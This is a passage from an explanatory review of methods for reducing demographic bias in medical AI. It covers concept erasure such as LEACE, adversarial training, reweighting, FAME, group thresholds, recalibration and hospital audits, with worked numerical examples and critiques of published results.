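| 10 | 0.524 | 0.572 | 0.536 |
| 100 | 0.581 | 0.732 | 0.671 |
| 300 | 0.644 | 0.853 | 0.793 |
| 500 | 0.669 | 0.897 | 0.856 |
| 700 | 0.691 | 0.952 | 0.887 |

The embedding that hid sex almost completely was nearly useless for predicting cancer. The chosen size of 500 also seems to have discarded some information about cancer, since the AUROC was higher with 700.

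Zheng and colleagues measured fairness as the gap in sensitivity between groups, which covers only half of equalised odds because it omits false-positive rates. For cancer within one year, the gap between men and women fell from 3.5 to 1.4 percentage points. If 1.4% of the 11,421 test scans preceded a cancer, one or two scans would be enough to change either group's sensitivity by two points. A model that flags almost nobody will also have a small gap, because its sensitivity will be low in both groups.

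In another experiment, the researchers deliberately flipped cancer labels for one sex in the training data. With the original embeddings, the gap in sensitivity between the sexes grew to nearly 1 as they flipped more of the men's labels. The gap never exceeded 0.046 with the debiased embeddings, but it would not show whether the damage had spread to both sexes, as may have happened here and did in the earlier treatment example.

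### Erasing a direction from a finished embedding

Linear concept erasure applies a fixed formula to an embedding and needs no adversary. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced an early version, iterative nullspace projection. Developers train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, which gives a list of weights w, and then remove the part of each embedding z that lies along w:

z′ = z − (w·z / w·w) w

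That classifier now gives every patient the same score. But another linear classifier can often still predict the attribute from a different direction, so developers train a new one and repeat the process. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing a single direction, the one between the two groups' averages, hid gender in word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and disturbed other information less.

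*LEACE* (2023) explains why one direction is enough. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average embedding, so groups with equal average embeddings get equal average scores. The paper proves that no linear classifier can then predict the group better than a constant guess, and that this is true only if the average embeddings are equal.

The method of the same name, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

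r(z) = z − W⁻¹PW(z − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the direction linked to the attribute, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. For two groups, the formula simplifies to

r(z) = z − c(z)d, where c(z) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d

where d is the difference between the group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together.

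Suppose each embedding has two numbers. The second is the patient's severity, 1 or −1, and the first is a measurement equal to severity plus 1 in women and severity minus 1 in men. The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so d = (2, 0), and c(z) is half the difference between the two numbers.

| Patient | Original | One round of nullspace projection | Removing the direction between averages | LEACE |
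|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, severe | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Woman, mild | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Man, severe | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Man, mild | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Subtracting the second number from the first identifies sex perfectly, so nullspace projection starts by removing the direction w = (1, −1). After one round, women still average 0.5 and men −0.5 on both numbers, and a new classifier can rank a random woman above a random man 75% of the time. A second round removes the only remaining direction, so every patient's representation becomes (0, 0) and all information about severity is lost.

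For the severely ill woman, c(z) = (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, so LEACE subtracts 0.5 × (2, 0) and gives (1, 1). Severely ill men also end up at (1, 1). Removing the direction between the averages also hides sex and keeps severity, but the average squared change is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

LEACE equalises group averages, like the residualisation that Kim and colleagues used, but once fitted it can process new patients without knowing their group. Both methods can miss group differences that don't show up in the averages. In the earlier example where only the product of two numbers revealed sex, both groups had an average of (0, 0), so LEACE would leave those embeddings unchanged and a neural network could still identify everyone's sex.

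### What erasure did to missed diagnoses

Askari and Golnari used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together from embeddings of CheXpert X-rays. They trained small neural networks to detect disease from the original and the edited embeddings, and measured how often each network labelled ill patients as healthy (the underdiagnosis rate). The table gives each group's underdiagnosis rate minus that of the largest group, which for age appears to be patients aged 60 to 80.

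| Group | BiomedCLIP, original | BiomedCLIP, erased | RAD-DINO, original | RAD-DINO, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black, compared with White | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

The age gaps narrowed for both encoders, and the gap for under-40s narrowed in all three repetitions with BiomedCLIP. Overall AUROC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. The results for race were inconclusive, since the confidence interval for the BiomedCLIP change included zero and the RAD-DINO gap hardly changed. Gaps by sex were close to zero throughout.

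For patients over 80, erasure changed the BiomedCLIP gap from −0.027 to +0.035, meaning the network went from missing illness less often in this group than in the reference group to missing it more often. This is probably because healthy X-rays are more common among young patients in CheXpert, so a network that can infer age will predict "no finding" more readily for young patients and less readily for old ones. Removing age information weakens both tendencies, which helps young patients but could harm the oldest.

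Erasure may have helped less with RAD-DINO because more nonlinearly encoded demographic information remained. After erasure, a nonlinear probe could still predict age from RAD-DINO with an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.561 from BiomedCLIP. The probe's AUROC for sex on RAD-DINO was 0.994. The disease classifiers were also nonlinear, so they could have used this information. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two encoders.

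The experiment is also some way from clinical use. Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE to all the records, including the test patients' records, because they wanted to study its effects rather than propose a product. Their confidence intervals are based on only three repetitions. In a second dataset, from the US National Institutes of Health, the gaps before any erasure were small and followed a different pattern.

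Removing demographic information did not protect privacy either, since an attack that predicts whether a patient's record was in the training data worked about equally well before and after.

### From one hospital to another

The largest test of whether such corrections last is by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the journal version of *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC chest X-rays, covering four labels (no finding, effusion, enlarged heart and collapsed lung) and four attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex combined). Two of the six training methods were adversarial. They also trained networks on CheXpert, skin images and retinal photographs.

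Networks for all three kinds of image encoded demographics and had unequal error rates across groups. For chest X-rays, the rate of missed illness differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation between encoding strength and gap size was 0.82 for age with the label "no finding", 0.71 for race with effusion, and 0.59 for sex with collapsed lung.

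Within MIMIC, the share of enlarged hearts that an ordinarily trained network missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Adversarial training could close this gap at a similar AUROC, as could a method that gives more weight to the worst-served group. Some corrections also narrowed gaps between groups on skin and eye images with little loss of AUROC.

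However, networks with smaller gaps in errors had drawbacks that AUROC does not measure. For "no finding", they tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. A hospital that reads the score as a probability could therefore get less reliable risk estimates for some groups. Their precision, the share of flagged patients who really have the label, was also lower on average.

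Yang and colleagues then tested the MIMIC networks on X-rays from five other datasets, including collections from Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUROC on MIMIC usually had a higher AUROC elsewhere too, but fairness was much less predictable. For effusion and age, the fairness gaps in MIMIC and in the outside data had a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lung and the combined race and sex groups, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that looked fairer in MIMIC tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, and only weakly positive for three more.

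One network trained on CheXpert missed illness about equally often in women and men when tested on CheXpert images. On MIMIC images, its rate of missed illness rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The developers could not have predicted this gap from the CheXpert results. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test clinical models on outside data.

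Removing demographic information worked better as a precaution for use at new hospitals. Choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led to smaller average gaps in outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap in MIMIC. Of the six training methods, an adversarial one gave the smallest average gap. The paper reports p-values as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, but they come from 1,000 resamples of the same 42 settings, and drawing more resamples would make them even smaller. They are therefore weak evidence of how often the advantage would hold at another hospital.

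Fairness can also fail to carry over to a new task, which matters when developers reuse embeddings. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) trained representations intended to be fair using one label, then used them to predict others. On health data, predictions of a label weakly related to the training label could differ more between groups than predictions from a baseline with no fairness method applied.

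### Why equal predictions cost accuracy

If a representation contains no information about group, any classifier that uses it will flag the same share of each group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this forces errors whenever a disease is more common in one group. The proof is short. If a share p of a group is ill and the model flags a share r, the group's error rate must be at least |p − r|, because the difference consists entirely of missed patients or false alarms. With prevalences p₁ and p₂ and the same r in both groups,

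error₁ + error₂ ≥ |p₁ − r| + |p₂ − r| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

If prevalence is 0.30 in one group and 0.10 in the other, the error rates must add up to at least 0.20.

| Share flagged in both groups | Minimum error, 30% ill | Minimum error, 10% ill |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% |

In the first row, the model misses at least two-thirds of the ill patients in the higher-risk group. No encoder or larger dataset can avoid this, and at least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more. Overall accuracy may hide the problem. If the lower-risk group makes up a tenth of patients, the overall error in the last row could be only 2%, all of it in that group.

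The bound disappears when prevalence is the same in both groups. Zhao and Gordon also show that if nearly the same decision rule is best for both groups, a fair representation brings their error rates closer together. Removing demographic information is therefore less risky for a disease that is equally common in both groups and looks the same in each.

The bound does not apply directly to LEACE, which only equalises averages, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for linear classifiers. Suppose that in both groups, ill patients score on average 2 points higher than healthy ones on a disease score. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second are ill, the first group's average is 0.4 points higher simply because more of its members are ill. Equalising the averages lowers every score in the first group by 0.4 relative to the second, so an ill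 patient in the first group scores lower than an equally ill patient in the second.

The effect on ranking follows from their formula. If the scores in each group follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC within each group is 0.92, meaning that an ill patient outranks a healthy patient from the same group 92% of the time. After erasure, an ill patient from the higher-prevalence group outranks a healthy patient from the other group only 87% of the time. The figure is 96% when the ill patient is from the lower-prevalence group and the healthy patient is from the higher-prevalence group.

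He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages separately among ill and healthy patients. On chest X-rays, they tried to detect collapsed lungs while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat one. Their version recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers lost with ordinary LEACE. It did so by leaving the overall averages different, so the embedding still reveals something about chest tubes through the diagnosis. The researchers have not tested the method on patient demographics.

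### Equal representations, unequal patients

Eike Petersen and colleagues argue more broadly in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that removing demographic information from a representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. For example, a breast cancer classifier that flagged men and women equally often would be useless. Accurate predictions can also reveal a patient's group, especially when they cover many diseases whose prevalence differs between groups.

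A weaker requirement is that representations match across groups only among patients with the same diagnosis. This allows for differences in prevalence and leads to equalised odds. But a single label such as "pneumonia" covers both mild and severe cases. If patients with the diagnosis tend to be sicker in one group, the encoder can match the groups only by giving similar vectors to patients whose illnesses differ in severity. A severely ill patient might then get the same risk score as a moderately ill patient from another group. The requirement also rules out risk scores that are well calibrated in each group, except in unusual cases.

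In this situation, removing demographic information leads to unequal treatment. The downstream classifier gives identical vectors the same output, but the encoder has already mapped similar patients to different vectors depending on their group. An auditor who examined only the classifier would miss this.

Counterfactual fairness is difficult to apply. To test whether an X-ray model would give a woman the same result if she were a man, researchers have to decide how her X-ray would differ. They could change the breast tissue, the size of the organs, the typical signs of the disease, or all of these. If they change all of these, the requirement becomes much the same as matching representations within each diagnosis.

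Petersen and colleagues accept that removing demographic information can help when developers have no labels from a new setting, and that a mild penalty on it may do less harm than strict removal. Their argument against removal is strongest where prevalence or severity really differs between groups. If the recorded difference comes from biased labels, a model that reproduces it is accurate only when measured against those labels.

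### When a gap closes by levelling down

A correction can narrow the gap between groups without helping any of them. Suppose a model is right for 90% of one group and 80% of another, and after a correction it is right for 82% and 79%. The gap has fallen from 10 points to 3, but both groups are worse off. Researchers call this levelling down. The max-min policy in the Oregon insurance data had this effect on a small scale.

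*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) measured this risk in medical images. It compared ordinary and adversarial training on 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, drawn from five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. The full study involved 660 training runs, including those for the methods and altered datasets described below. When the training and test images came from the same source, adversarial training lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in every combination. Any gap that narrowed in these tests must therefore have narrowed because the better-served group lost more accuracy.

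The researchers also argue on theoretical grounds that removal cannot be both effective and harmless when the test data match the training data. They call removal effective if it takes out demographic information that an ordinary model would have used, and harmless if it loses nothing that helps with prediction. They assume that an ordinary model keeps only information that is useful for predicting the label. Any demographic information it keeps is therefore useful, and removing it loses something that helps with prediction.

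That assumption does not fit the frozen foundation models used in this field. Even networks with random weights encode some information about race, so a general-purpose encoder may well contain demographic information that a particular diagnosis doesn't need. Removing that information could be harmless, but it probably wouldn't make the decisions fairer either.

Removing demographic information is more likely to help when the training data are biased and the clinic's data are not. Jones and colleagues simulated this by dropping patients, corrupting images or changing labels in one group's training data, then testing on unaltered images. Removing the attribute through adversarial training raised that group's accuracy only when the images were corrupted and the attribute was easy to predict from them. It helped little when patients were missing or labels were wrong. When the attribute was hard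 to predict, adversarial training substantially lowered accuracy in both groups, possibly because removing faint demographic signals also removes signs of disease.

As in the study by Yang and colleagues, hiding demographics was more useful when the test data differed from the training data. But developers rarely know in advance how a new hospital's data will differ, and a correction that helps with one kind of bias can do harm with another.

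To detect levelling down, auditors need each group's error rates before and after the correction. The narrower age gap in Askari and Golnari's study could mean that the network missed illness less often in young patients, more often in the reference group, or both.

### Why erasure helped in one study and not in another

Two 2026 studies removed demographics from chest X-ray embeddings. Askari and Golnari narrowed the age gaps in missed illness but found no clear benefit for race. Kim and colleagues found that removing race left the racial gap in AUROC almost unchanged. These results are compatible because the studies measured gaps for different attributes and with different metrics, and error rates at a threshold can change while AUROC does not.

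Erasure can change a classifier's errors only if the classifier was using the attribute, and that depends on the data used to fit it. Sharma tested this by erasing age and sex from six foundation models for retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Disease AUROC fell in all 12 combinations of model and task, by up to 0.09. To find out whether the classifiers had used demographics as a shortcut or erasure had removed real signs of disease, he ran the test again on matched patients:

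1. Pair each ill patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by no more than two years.
2. Retrain the disease classifier on these pairs, erase age and sex, and measure the fall in AUROC.
3. Repeat the erasure with ages and sexes shuffled among patients, and subtract the resulting fall, which is the cost of removing any two directions.
4. Repeat with 20 different sets of pairs.

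In matched pairs, age and sex no longer help to predict the disease, so if erasure still lowers the AUROC, it must be removing signs of the disease itself. One small glaucoma dataset had too few patients to match on sex as well as age. Sharma found no remaining fall in AUROC above 0.005, the smallest that the test could reliably detect. The original falls therefore happened mostly because classifiers could no longer use age and sex to predict who was ill.

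The AUROC lost by erasing age depended more on the mix of patients than on how strongly the encoder represented age. In the small glaucoma dataset, the encoder with the weakest age signal lost the most AUROC. When Sharma chose younger healthy patients for a larger glaucoma dataset, the average age difference between ill and healthy patients grew from 5.3 to 9.3 years. One encoder's loss nearly doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058, although the encoder and the ill patients were the same.

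Using age in this way is not always unfair. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, so age can be useful evidence in a screening programme. In the small dataset, however, the healthy volunteers were younger than the patients because of how the researchers recruited them. A classifier that learned this difference would overestimate the risk for healthy older people in an ordinary clinic, and removing age could help there.

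Further training may undo a successful erasure. When Sharma fine-tuned part of one encoder on the small glaucoma dataset, the correlation between age and the glaucoma score among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. The encoder's AUROC for glaucoma hardly changed, so a standard accuracy check would not have detected the stronger correlation.

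## What can be done without removing demographic information?

Developers can leave demographic information in a representation and instead choose a different outcome for the model to predict, change how much each patient's error counts during training, set a separate decision threshold for each group, or track errors once a hospital is using the model. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* counted 267 papers that tried to reduce bias. About 66% intervened during training, 36% changed the data beforehand and 12% adjusted the output afterwards, and some did more than one of these.

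### Choosing a target closer to need

In the care management study, predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The model's inputs can stay the same, but developers have to find a measure of need that is less distorted by unequal care than cost is.

Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies and found only three that changed the predicted outcome. One was the care management study, and another concerned knee pain. Radiologists grade arthritis on knee X-rays using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients reported much more pain than other patients, and differences in these grades explained only 9% of the gap.

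The researchers who studied knee pain trained a network to predict the pain patients reported instead of the radiologist's grade. In 1,295 new patients, its score explained 43% of the racial gap in pain. The score also predicted pain within racial groups, so the network was not just recognising race. In a simulation, using the score in place of the grade would have raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for surgery from 11% to 22%.

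### Correcting labels for missed diagnoses

Sometimes the prediction target is right but the records miss more cases in one group than in another. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for diseases that get steadily worse. The method estimates who doctors would have diagnosed if they had tested everyone as often as the best-monitored group.

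In their simulation, doctors test 10% of early-stage patients in the well-monitored group at each time point, but only 5% in the other group. Over ten time points, a patient who stays at the early stage has a 65% chance of a diagnosis in the first group and a 40% chance in the second. The correction has four steps:

1. Fit a hidden Markov model, which treats the disease as moving through unseen stages (none, early and late) that only a test reveals. The fit estimates how fast the disease develops and how often doctors test each group at each stage.
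2. For each undiagnosed patient in the less-tested group, estimate the probability of a diagnosis at the other group's testing rate.
3. Use these probabilities to relabel some of those patients as cases. All other labels stay the same.
4. Train an ordinary prediction model on the corrected labels.

The final model can still use group membership to predict real differences in disease. The correction targets only the effect of unequal testing.

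The researchers applied this correction to kidney disease in UK health records. The well-monitored group was patients with diabetes, whose odds of having a particular urine test within six months were about ten times those of other patients. For patients without diabetes, the number of diagnoses expected at the higher testing rate was 1.55 times the number the standard model predicted. The correction reduced this ratio to 1.01, where 1 is ideal.

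Nobody can observe the diagnoses that more testing would have produced, so these ratios depend on the hidden Markov model being right. The simulation, in which the ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.02, is better evidence because the researchers knew each patient's true stage. The kidney study compared groups by diabetes status, so it does not show how well the method corrects unequal testing by sex or ethnicity. The method assumes that doctors test late-stage patients equally often in every group, which may be false for people with poor access to care.

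Developers need correct labels for testing as well as training. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found that testing a model against biased labels misrepresented the gap in its performance between age groups.

If a group has too few records rather than wrong ones, developers can collect more. AEquity, the label-comparison method mentioned earlier, can also guide this collection. On chest X-rays, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that guided collection reduced gaps in AUROC by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding.

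### Reweighting and the worst-off group

Reweighting makes some patients' errors count more during training. A common version gives patients in group g with label y the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 mothers are Black, and doctors recorded postpartum depression in 100 mothers, 10 of them Black. If the diagnosis were unrelated to race, 20 of the 100 would be Black, so each of the 10 gets a weight of 2. The weighted data then have the same rate of depression in every group. Weighting helps if doctors missed cases among Black mothers, but it introduces an error if the true rates differ.

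*Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* describes a study of Medicaid patients in which reweighting reduced bias between Black and White patients' depression scores more than leaving race out did.

Another approach trains the model for whichever group it serves worst. If L_g(θ) is the average error in group g for a model with parameters θ, the objective is

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

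Suppose one model has an error of 0.30 in a group with 90% of the patients and 0.60 in the other group, and a second model has errors of 0.40 and 0.45. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average error is lower (0.33 compared with about 0.41). Worst-group training selects the second because its highest group error is lower (0.45 compared with 0.60). Choosing the second model reduces error in the smaller group but raises it by a third in the larger group.

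During training, the algorithm raises the weight of the group with the highest error, and one group can end up with nearly all the weight. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to prevent this when training on chest CT scans. In a standard form of this penalty, each group's weight is proportional to exp(L_g/τ), where L_g is the group's error and τ sets the penalty's strength. With errors of 0.60 and 0.40 and τ = 0.2, the groups get 73% and 27% of the weight, rather than the 100% and 0% they would get without the penalty.

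Worst-group training has not clearly been worth the extra complexity. Zhang (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared nine methods on MIMIC and CheXpert. Those designed to help the worst-off group did no better than simply balancing the data. Methods that equalised performance between groups did so by making it worse for all groups, which is the levelling down described earlier. One possible reason is that some groups have noisier labels or images. Their error would stay high however much weight they got, and the extra weight would only reduce accuracy for the other groups.

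### FAME: weighting the sources of data

*Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* presents FAME, a model that keeps demographics as an input but is designed to limit their influence. For each patient, it computes separate embeddings from demographics, structured hospital data and clinical notes. It gives more weight to the sources that appear fairer, then combines all three embeddings to make a prediction.

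FAME measures fairness with an error distribution disparity index. If ER_s is the share of wrong predictions in group s and OER is the share among all patients, then

EDDI_s = (ER_s − OER) / max(OER, 1 − OER)

An earlier version averaged these values, so positive and negative ones could cancel out. FAME squares them first. For an attribute with |S| groups,

EDDI = (1/|S|) × √(Σ EDDI_s²)

If the overall error rate is 10%, with 8% in one group and 12% in another of equal size, the groups' values are −0.022 and +0.022. Their average is zero, while FAME's index is 0.016, or 1.6%.

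The index has two weaknesses. It gives a missed death and a false alarm the same weight. It also shrinks as the number of groups grows, because |S| is outside the square root. Four groups that each differ from the overall rate by two points would score only 1.1%.

After each round of training, FAME averages the index over age, ethnicity and insurance for each source m and updates that source's weight:

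new w_m = old w_m + γ × (highest index of any source − index of source m)

The source with the highest index gets no increase in weight, and the software then rescales the weights to add up to 1. FAME also learns a filter that scales each number in the combined embedding. The model's training loss is the prediction error plus λ times the index, with λ set to 0.8.

The researchers tested FAME on 33,721 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III. Each cell below gives the AUROC, the disparity index, and the average gap between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates, in that order. The disparity index and the gap are percentages, and lower is better for both.

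| Model | Death | Long stay | Ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demographics | 0.90; 0.79; 5.80 | 0.98; 0.55; 2.83 | 0.78; 1.29; 2.58 |
| Adversarial training | 0.93; 2.40; 9.91 | 0.96; 2.39; 5.70 | 0.84; 1.73; 15.70 |
| Fair Patient Model | 0.93; 6.94; 14.10 | 0.96; 3.43; 11.10 | 0.83; 7.51; 13.50 |
| FairEHR-CLP | 0.92; 8.84; 16.10 | 0.96; 3.85; 12.75 | 0.84; 9.67; 16.40 |
| FAME | 0.94; 0.44; 4.25 | 1.00; 0.02; 0.06 | 0.84; 2.77; 0.55 |

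Among the four existing methods, leaving out demographics gave the lowest disparity index on every task. It also gave the lowest AUROC for death and ventilation, but the highest for long stays. FAME did better than leaving out demographics in most respects, but its disparity index for ventilation was more than twice as high.

A second set of tests removed parts of FAME.

| Version | Death | Long stay | Ventilation |
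|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data only | 0.83; 2.08; 5.20 | 0.76; 1.34; 4.24 | 0.80; 4.72; 8.23 |
| Notes only | 0.93; 0.82; 4.80 | 0.96; 0.66; 4.01 | 0.78; 1.98; 2.75 |
| All sources, equal weights | 0.93; 1.39; 6.91 | 0.96; 0.34; 3.97 | 0.83; 3.11; 6.93 |
| Filter only | 0.86; 6.82; 15.53 | 1.00; 0.09; 0.20 | 0.67; 4.59; 8.79 |
| Fairness weights only | 0.92; 1.66; 7.00 | 1.00; 0.07; 0.06 | 0.88; 4.96; 7.17 |
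| Full FAME | 0.94; 0.44; 4.25 | 1.00; 0.02; 0.06 | 0.84; 2.77; 0.55 |

The paper attributes much of the improvement to the fairness weights, but the table provides little evidence for this. Used alone, the weights produced a higher disparity index than equal weights did when predicting both death and ventilation. FAME calculates the weights from small classifiers that it never trains, so their error rates are weak evidence of how fairly a trained model would use each source. Adding the filter to the weights lowered the average disparity index for ethnicity from 5.31 to 0.47, but raised it for age from 0.99 to 1.85.

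The perfect AUROC for long stays is also suspicious, because nobody can predict without error from one day of data who will stay a week. The paper says it used only the first 24 hours, but its appendix describes combining the notes from each patient's first intensive-care stay. Any later notes included would reveal how long the patient stayed. The paper also defines a long stay inconsistently, as at least seven days in one passage and more than three in another.

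The ventilation label includes oxygen therapy, and 90% of patients are positive. A model that predicted "yes" for nearly everyone would have almost no gap between groups in true-positive or false-positive rates, which may explain FAME's 0.55. The paper does not report error rates for each group, so readers cannot check whether predictions improved for any of them. All the data come from one hospital.

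### Separate thresholds and recalibration

Developers can also adjust a finished model's output. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* describes a method that gives each group its own threshold and flags patients whose scores are at or above their group's threshold. The method searches for the thresholds that produce the fewest errors while keeping the gaps between groups within a set limit.

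In the earlier example with bell curves, a shared threshold of 0.5 detected 69% of ill patients in Group 1 but only 58% in Group 2, whose scores were all 0.3 lower. Lowering Group 2's threshold to 0.2 raises its detection rate to 69% and its false-positive rate from 21% to 31%. If 100 of 1,000 patients in Group 2 are ill, the lower threshold detects 11 more of them and causes 87 more false alarms.

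Recalibration instead adjusts each group's scores to match how often its patients are actually ill. Suppose 200 patients in each group have a score of 20%, and 40 of them in Group 1 and 60 in Group 2 turn out to be ill. The score is right for Group 1, but recalibration raises it to 30% for Group 2. If the hospital treats patients with scores above 25%, these Group 2 patients now qualify for treatment.

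These two remedies conflict when the outcome is more common in one group, as *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* explains. Suppose 10% of Group 1 and 5% of Group 2 are ill in the bell-curve example. The last column shows the risk of illness for a patient whose score is exactly at the threshold.

| Group and threshold | Ill patients detected | False-positive rate | Risk at threshold |
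|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, 0.50 | 69% | 31% | 10% |
| Group 2, 0.50 (shared threshold) | 58% | 21% | 6.6% |
| Group 2, 0.20 (equal error rates) | 69% | 31% | 5% |
| Group 2, 0.95 (equal risk) | 40% | 11% | 10% |

To equalise error rates, the hospital would have to treat Group 2 patients at half the risk it requires in Group 1, but using the same risk threshold for both groups would miss 60% of the ill patients in Group 2. The better choice depends on the treatment. If a drug has serious side effects, the hospital should usually require the same risk in both groups before prescribing it. If a missed illness is much worse than a false alarm, the hospital could lower the threshold for everyone.

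In practice, changing thresholds has only partly worked:

- *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a model for detecting opioid misuse that missed cases at different rates across ethnic groups. Race-specific thresholds and recalibration only partly reduced the resulting inequities in referrals for treatment.
- *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making* equalised error rates by age and insurance, but no threshold method achieved this for Native American patients.
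- In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, separate thresholds made little difference for large groups and worsened predictions for small ones, such as patients under 30. The probable cause is that a threshold chosen from a few patients does not suit new ones.

### The objection to treating groups differently

With separate thresholds, two patients with the same score can receive different care because of their race, which many people consider unfair in itself. *Designing equitable algorithms* notes that some legal scholars think certain forms of algorithmic decision-making may conflict with constitutional or regulatory protections for racial and ethnic groups. A hospital would therefore need legal advice even though, as described earlier, US health rules do not generally ban demographic inputs.

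The usual reply is that patients with equal scores do not always have equal risk. In the recalibration example, patients in Group 2 with a score of 20% had a 30% risk, so with a shared threshold on the original scores, some patients would go untreated despite being at higher risk than others who receive treatment. If the scores are recalibrated before one risk threshold is applied, patients with the same estimated risk get the same decision.

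This reply works for recalibration but not for thresholds that equalise error rates, which can treat patients with the same risk differently. Some versions choose at random between two thresholds to meet the fairness limit exactly, so two patients from the same group with the same score may get different decisions. The reply also fails if the recorded outcomes are biased. If doctors missed half the cases in Group 2, recalibration would lower that group's scores to match the faulty record.

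Both remedies require the hospital to know each patient's group at the time of the decision. That is often impossible for race, because many patient records don't include it.

### Reporting errors by group

A hospital can test a model on its own patients before using it. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* tested an existing US government model on patients in Maryland and Florida. Retraining the model on local data made it more accurate and reduced bias between groups.

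Small groups make such audits difficult. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* examined a commercial model that identifies patients who may be near the end of life. In one hospital department, clinicians labeled 305 patients, and the model detected only 20% of the 133 positive cases. It detected none of the positive cases among patients in their fifties. Many other subgroups had fewer than ten patients for a given measure, too few for a firm conclusion.

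A model's estimated sensitivity is imprecise even in a larger group. If the model detects 40 of 50 ill patients, the estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) proposes using unlabelled records alongside the labelled ones to make these estimates more precise.

Monitoring has a further problem once staff act on the predictions. If a model correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate and staff prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. If staff respond faster to warnings about men, the model will appear to raise more false alarms for men. Hospitals therefore need to record what staff did after each warning as well as what happened to the patient.

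### Letting the model abstain

A model can also leave uncertain cases to a clinician instead of making a prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted probability p, a simple rule is to predict only if the larger of p and 1 − p is at least a threshold such as 0.8.

Letting a model abstain from some predictions can close a gap in error rates between groups but open a gap in who gets a prediction. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2. When allowed to abstain, it does so for 10% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2, and is wrong for 6% of the remaining patients in each group. The error rates now match, but patients in Group 2 are four times as likely to get no prediction. If clinicians undertreat Group 2 when they decide without the model, abstention leaves more of its patients undertreated. An audit should report how often the model abstains for each group and what happens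 to the patients who get no prediction.

Gadhoumi and colleagues do not list abstention among the techniques from the 35 studies they reviewed, so their review provides no evidence on whether abstention makes care fairer.

### What hospitals have measured

About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those hospitals, 61% evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to evaluate their models. In 2024, 57% of hospitals with such models reported checking all or most of them for bias. These figures are self-reported, and a check for bias could range from a brief review to a full audit.

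Some hospitals have published their own results. In *Developing and applying the BE-FAIR equity framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and Crase audited a model that UC Davis Health uses to plan care for its patient population. They compared its predictions by race and neighbourhood and found that AUROC varied among demographic groups. The audit examined predictions, so it does not show whether patients' care became more equal.

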